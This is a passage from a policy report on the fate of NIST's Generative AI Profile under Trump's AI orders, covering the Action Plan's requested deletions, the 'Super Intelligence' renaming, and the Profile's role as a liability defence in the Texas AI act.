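Three days later Trump signed Executive Order 14179, "Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence". He directed senior White House advisers to review everything agencies had done under the old order and identify actions that conflicted with, or might obstruct, a new policy of sustaining US dominance in AI. Agency heads then had to "suspend, revise, or rescind" those actions where appropriate and lawful, or propose doing so.

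The Profile was within the scope of this review, but Trump did not name it in the order. He did name two memos from the White House budget office, M-24-10 on federal use of AI and M-24-18 on buying it, and gave the office 60 days to revise them. The office replaced both in April 2025. The administration has apparently not published a list of the other actions its reviewers identified, and there is no public sign that they named the Profile. They may have judged it harmless or never considered it individually.

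It is hard to call the Profile an obstacle to AI development, because it is voluntary and a company that finds it burdensome can ignore it. But customers and regulators sometimes come to expect companies to follow voluntary guidance, and parts of the Profile cover subjects that the new administration wanted NIST to stop discussing.

### The AI Action Plan

The administration was more specific in its AI Action Plan, published on 23 July 2025. AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), an archived copy of the text, recommends that NIST revise the AI RMF "to eliminate references to misinformation, Diversity, Equity, and Inclusion, and climate change", but sets no deadline. Under the plan, the budget office would also work with agencies to revise or repeal rules and guidance documents that "unnecessarily hinder AI development or deployment". This could cover the Profile, though the recommendation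 does not single it out.

The instruction to NIST names the framework, not the Profile. It could also be read to cover the Profile, whose full title begins with "Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework". But NIST seems to have read it narrowly, since the website of its AI resource centre describes the task as revising the "AI RMF (1.0)", the document of January 2023.

Even under a narrow reading, NIST could either delete a few phrases or rewrite every passage on related subjects. The framework's executive summary contains none of the three terms, but it mentions sustainability, "inequitable" outcomes and harm to the environment. One category of the govern function is about diversity, equity, inclusion and accessibility in the workforce.

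If NIST made the same edits to the Profile, they would probably affect three of its 12 risks. This is an inference from the risks' subject matter, since neither the White House nor NIST has published a list of which risks would be affected.

- **Information integrity** is the closest match. In its announcement of the final Profile, NIST described one of the risks as "the production of mis- and disinformation". About a third of the suggested actions have this tag, so removing the subject entirely would mean rewriting much of the document. Many of those actions are about content provenance, however, and NIST could keep them as protection against deepfakes, which the Action Plan also supports.
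- **Harmful bias or homogenization** overlaps with diversity, equity and inclusion where it deals with discrimination. Homogenization is about outputs becoming too uniform, which is a problem whatever one thinks of diversity programmes.
- **Environmental impacts** has only four tagged actions, and NIST could describe energy use without mentioning climate change.

If NIST merged or renumbered the framework's subcategories in a revision, the Profile's action codes, such as MS-2.5-003, would no longer match them, even if the advice stayed the same.

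### Arguments over the deletions

The administration defended the change mainly on free-speech grounds. It argued in the plan that AI will play a large part in education, work and the media, so government policy should not interfere with free expression. It also wanted the AI systems the government buys to reflect "truth rather than social engineering agendas". *White House unveils AI Action Plan*, a report from IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, quoted that phrase alongside the instruction to NIST. The administration objected to diversity, equity and inclusion on the grounds that such ideas distort facts about subjects like race and sex, according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *America’s AI action plan aims to gut regulation and expand manufacturing* (2025).

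The Bulletin's article questioned the plan's wider case for deregulation, pointing out that the United States had "little red tape to remove" compared with the European Union, or even with China in some respects. That objection is especially strong for the AI RMF, because deleting words from voluntary guidance relieves no company of a legal duty.

The law firm Arnold & Porter warned in *America's AI Action Plan* (2025), a briefing for companies, that organisations relying on the framework may have to supplement it if they still want protection against the risks NIST removes from it. A large bank could write its own policy on bias, but a small firm that adopted the framework because it had no specialists would find this harder.

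The free-speech argument is more convincing for misinformation than for bias. Guidance on misinformation requires somebody to decide what is false, and companies may feel pressure to follow a federal agency's advice on that even when it is voluntary. But a lender whose model treats applicants differently because of their race can break the law whatever the framework contains, so removing bias from the framework would make the guidance less useful and leave the lender's legal obligations unchanged.

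### The position in late 2026

NIST does not appear to have published a revised framework or Profile by early December 2026. In June the agency's main web page on the subject, *AI Risk Management Framework*, carried the notice "The AI RMF 1.0 is being revised" and still listed the July 2024 Profile. In August the resource centre's website described a new version as "in progress". Neither page mentioned a revision of the Profile.

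By 5 December, 500 days had passed since the Action Plan, nearly twice as long as Biden gave NIST to produce the whole Profile. NIST may be making larger changes than the plan requested, so the delay doesn't necessarily show reluctance. The agency has always described the framework as a living document that it would review regularly.

NIST's Information Technology Laboratory is responsible for the framework. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which replaced the AI Safety Institute in June 2025, is a separate part of NIST with different priorities. In slides from March, NIST (2026) listed the centre's aims as supporting the adoption of American AI at home and abroad, tracking competition with China, supporting secure deployment and protecting American AI from adversaries.

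NIST has continued to use the profile format. On 7 April 2026 it released a concept note, an early outline for discussion, for an AI RMF profile on trustworthy AI in critical infrastructure. The finished profile will suggest specific practices for operators to consider when they use AI. Biden's order had also covered critical infrastructure, but NIST is now working on the subject without it. Use of the framework is voluntary.

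### "Super Intelligence" and the new numbering

On 29 September 2026 Trump signed Executive Order 14434, "Inaugurating the Era of Super Intelligence". It directs federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" or "SI" instead of "artificial intelligence" or "AI". Superintelligence ordinarily means a hypothetical system far more capable than people, but the order applies the term to existing technology too. Citing the order, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, a federal bank regulator, says in a footnote to its guidance that the term covers everything in the statutory definition of AI as well as the technology's "promise, potential, and rapidly advancing capabilities" (OCC, 2026).

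The change does not rename the Profile. According to *Executive Order Rebrands AI as “Super Intelligence”* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley, the order applies to new documents, and earlier ones stay as they are unless an agency or Congress changes them. Dickey, in *AI by any other name* (2026), also concluded that agencies do not need to rewrite historical documents. The order gave the president's science adviser 60 days, until 28 November, to propose a legal definition of "super intelligence" and possible changes to existing statutes. Wiley's lawyers thought the proposals could extend to the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act, the law that required the AI RMF.

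NIST quickly began to change its vocabulary, and by 30 September it had retitled its topic page on artificial intelligence *Super intelligence*. A notice on that page says NIST is updating its communications "as directed". But the page's menu still listed the "AI Risk Management Framework" and the concept note under their old names. On NIST's computer security site, the *artificial intelligence* topic page notes that many earlier publications use the older term. *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (Giella, 2026) reported in December that some other agencies still used "AI".

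NIST also numbers its new documents differently. In November it released a draft guide to attacks on machine learning systems as SP 2400-102. Hamin and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, describe it as building on the "historical" NIST AI 100-2 series, and their summary refers to "SI systems". Two weeks later, NIST released SP 2400-801, *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), a draft on measuring how much these systems add to what people can do. NIST gave the public 90 days to comment on it, compared with 34 for the draft Profile.

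The Profile still seems to be numbered NIST AI 600-1. If NIST revises it, the new version could plausibly have a number in the 2400 series and "Super Intelligence" in its title. A new title could matter in Texas, where a state law refers to the Profile by its full title.

### The defence in Texas law

Governor Greg Abbott signed the Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act (HB 149) on 22 June 2025, five months after Trump revoked the order. The act took effect on 1 January 2026. It gives the Profile a legal role that Biden's order never gave it, although that role is narrower than a general exemption for companies that follow NIST's advice.

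The act covers people and companies that do business in Texas, offer products or services used by its residents, or develop or deploy AI systems there. It prohibits certain deliberate uses of AI, such as deploying a system intended to encourage self-harm or crime, or using one with the intent to discriminate unlawfully against a protected group. A difference in outcomes between groups is not enough on its own to prove intent to discriminate.

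Only the state attorney general can sue under these provisions. The attorney general must first notify the company and wait 60 days. If the company fixes the violation in that time, changes its policies where necessary and confirms this in writing with supporting documents, the attorney general cannot sue. Otherwise, the penalties are $10,000 to $12,000 for each violation that a court considers curable, $80,000 to $200,000 for each one it considers incurable, and up to $40,000 a day for a continuing violation.

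The Profile comes in if the case reaches court. Under Section 552.105(e), a defendant cannot be liable if it discovers the violation in one of these ways:

- through feedback from a developer, deployer or anyone else who believes a violation has occurred
- through testing, including red-teaming
- by following guidelines from state agencies
- through an internal review process, if the defendant "substantially complies" with the most recent version of the Profile or another recognised AI risk management framework

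Following the Profile is therefore not a defence by itself, because the company must also have discovered the violation through its own internal review. The Profile is also not essential, since the company could follow a different recognised framework or discover the problem through testing or a complaint.

Suppose a letting agency's sales staff secretly instruct a chatbot to discourage applicants of a particular religion, and the agency's auditors find the instruction during a routine review. The agency has a defence if it substantially complies with the Profile, but if it follows no framework, the discovery would not protect it under this part of the act. If the agency had instead discovered the violation through a rejected applicant's complaint, it would have a defence without following any framework.

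A company can avoid a lawsuit by fixing the problem within 60 days, so the defence probably matters most for violations it cannot undo, which also carry the highest penalties. The act separately presumes that defendants used reasonable care, and the attorney general has to rebut that presumption.

It is hard to tell what "substantially complies" would mean for the Profile, because it is an unranked list of suggestions and the act does not set a minimum number of actions or identify any as essential. A sensible company would record which actions it adopted and why it rejected the others, in case the attorney general or a court later asked. The act applies to all AI systems, while the Profile is about generative AI. A company whose only AI system is a conventional credit-scoring model would do better to rely on the AI RMF itself, which should count as another recognised framework.

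### What "most recent version" would mean after a revision

For now, the July 2024 text is the most recent version. If NIST published a revised Profile, the Texas defence would refer to the new text without any action by the state's legislators. The act has no transition period for companies that built their procedures around the old text. It also does not specify whether a company must follow the version in force when the violation happened, when the company discovered it or when the case reached court.

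Deletions would cause companies little trouble. A company that kept its controls on misinformation after NIST removed the subject would be doing more than the new version suggested and would presumably still comply with the rest. Additions would be harder for companies. If NIST added a long set of actions on AI agents, a company that deployed agents and still followed the 2024 text might no longer be in substantial compliance. Deletions could still weaken the act's practical effect. If NIST removed bias from the Profile, a company could stop checking for it and keep this defence, although intentional discrimination would still be illegal.

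The act names the "Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework: Generative Artificial Intelligence Profile", so a lawyer could argue that a retitled "Super Intelligence" profile is a different document. A court would probably reject that argument if NIST presented the new document as a revision. If NIST instead absorbed its generative AI advice into a new framework and stopped publishing a separate profile, the 2024 text might remain the most recent version indefinitely. In either case, companies could use another recognised framework, which the act also allows.

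The act could also lose its force if the federal government blocked state regulation of AI. Abbott wrote in a statement filed with the bill that if federal law prohibited states from enforcing AI rules, state agencies would have to take whatever action was necessary to protect Texas's federal funding.
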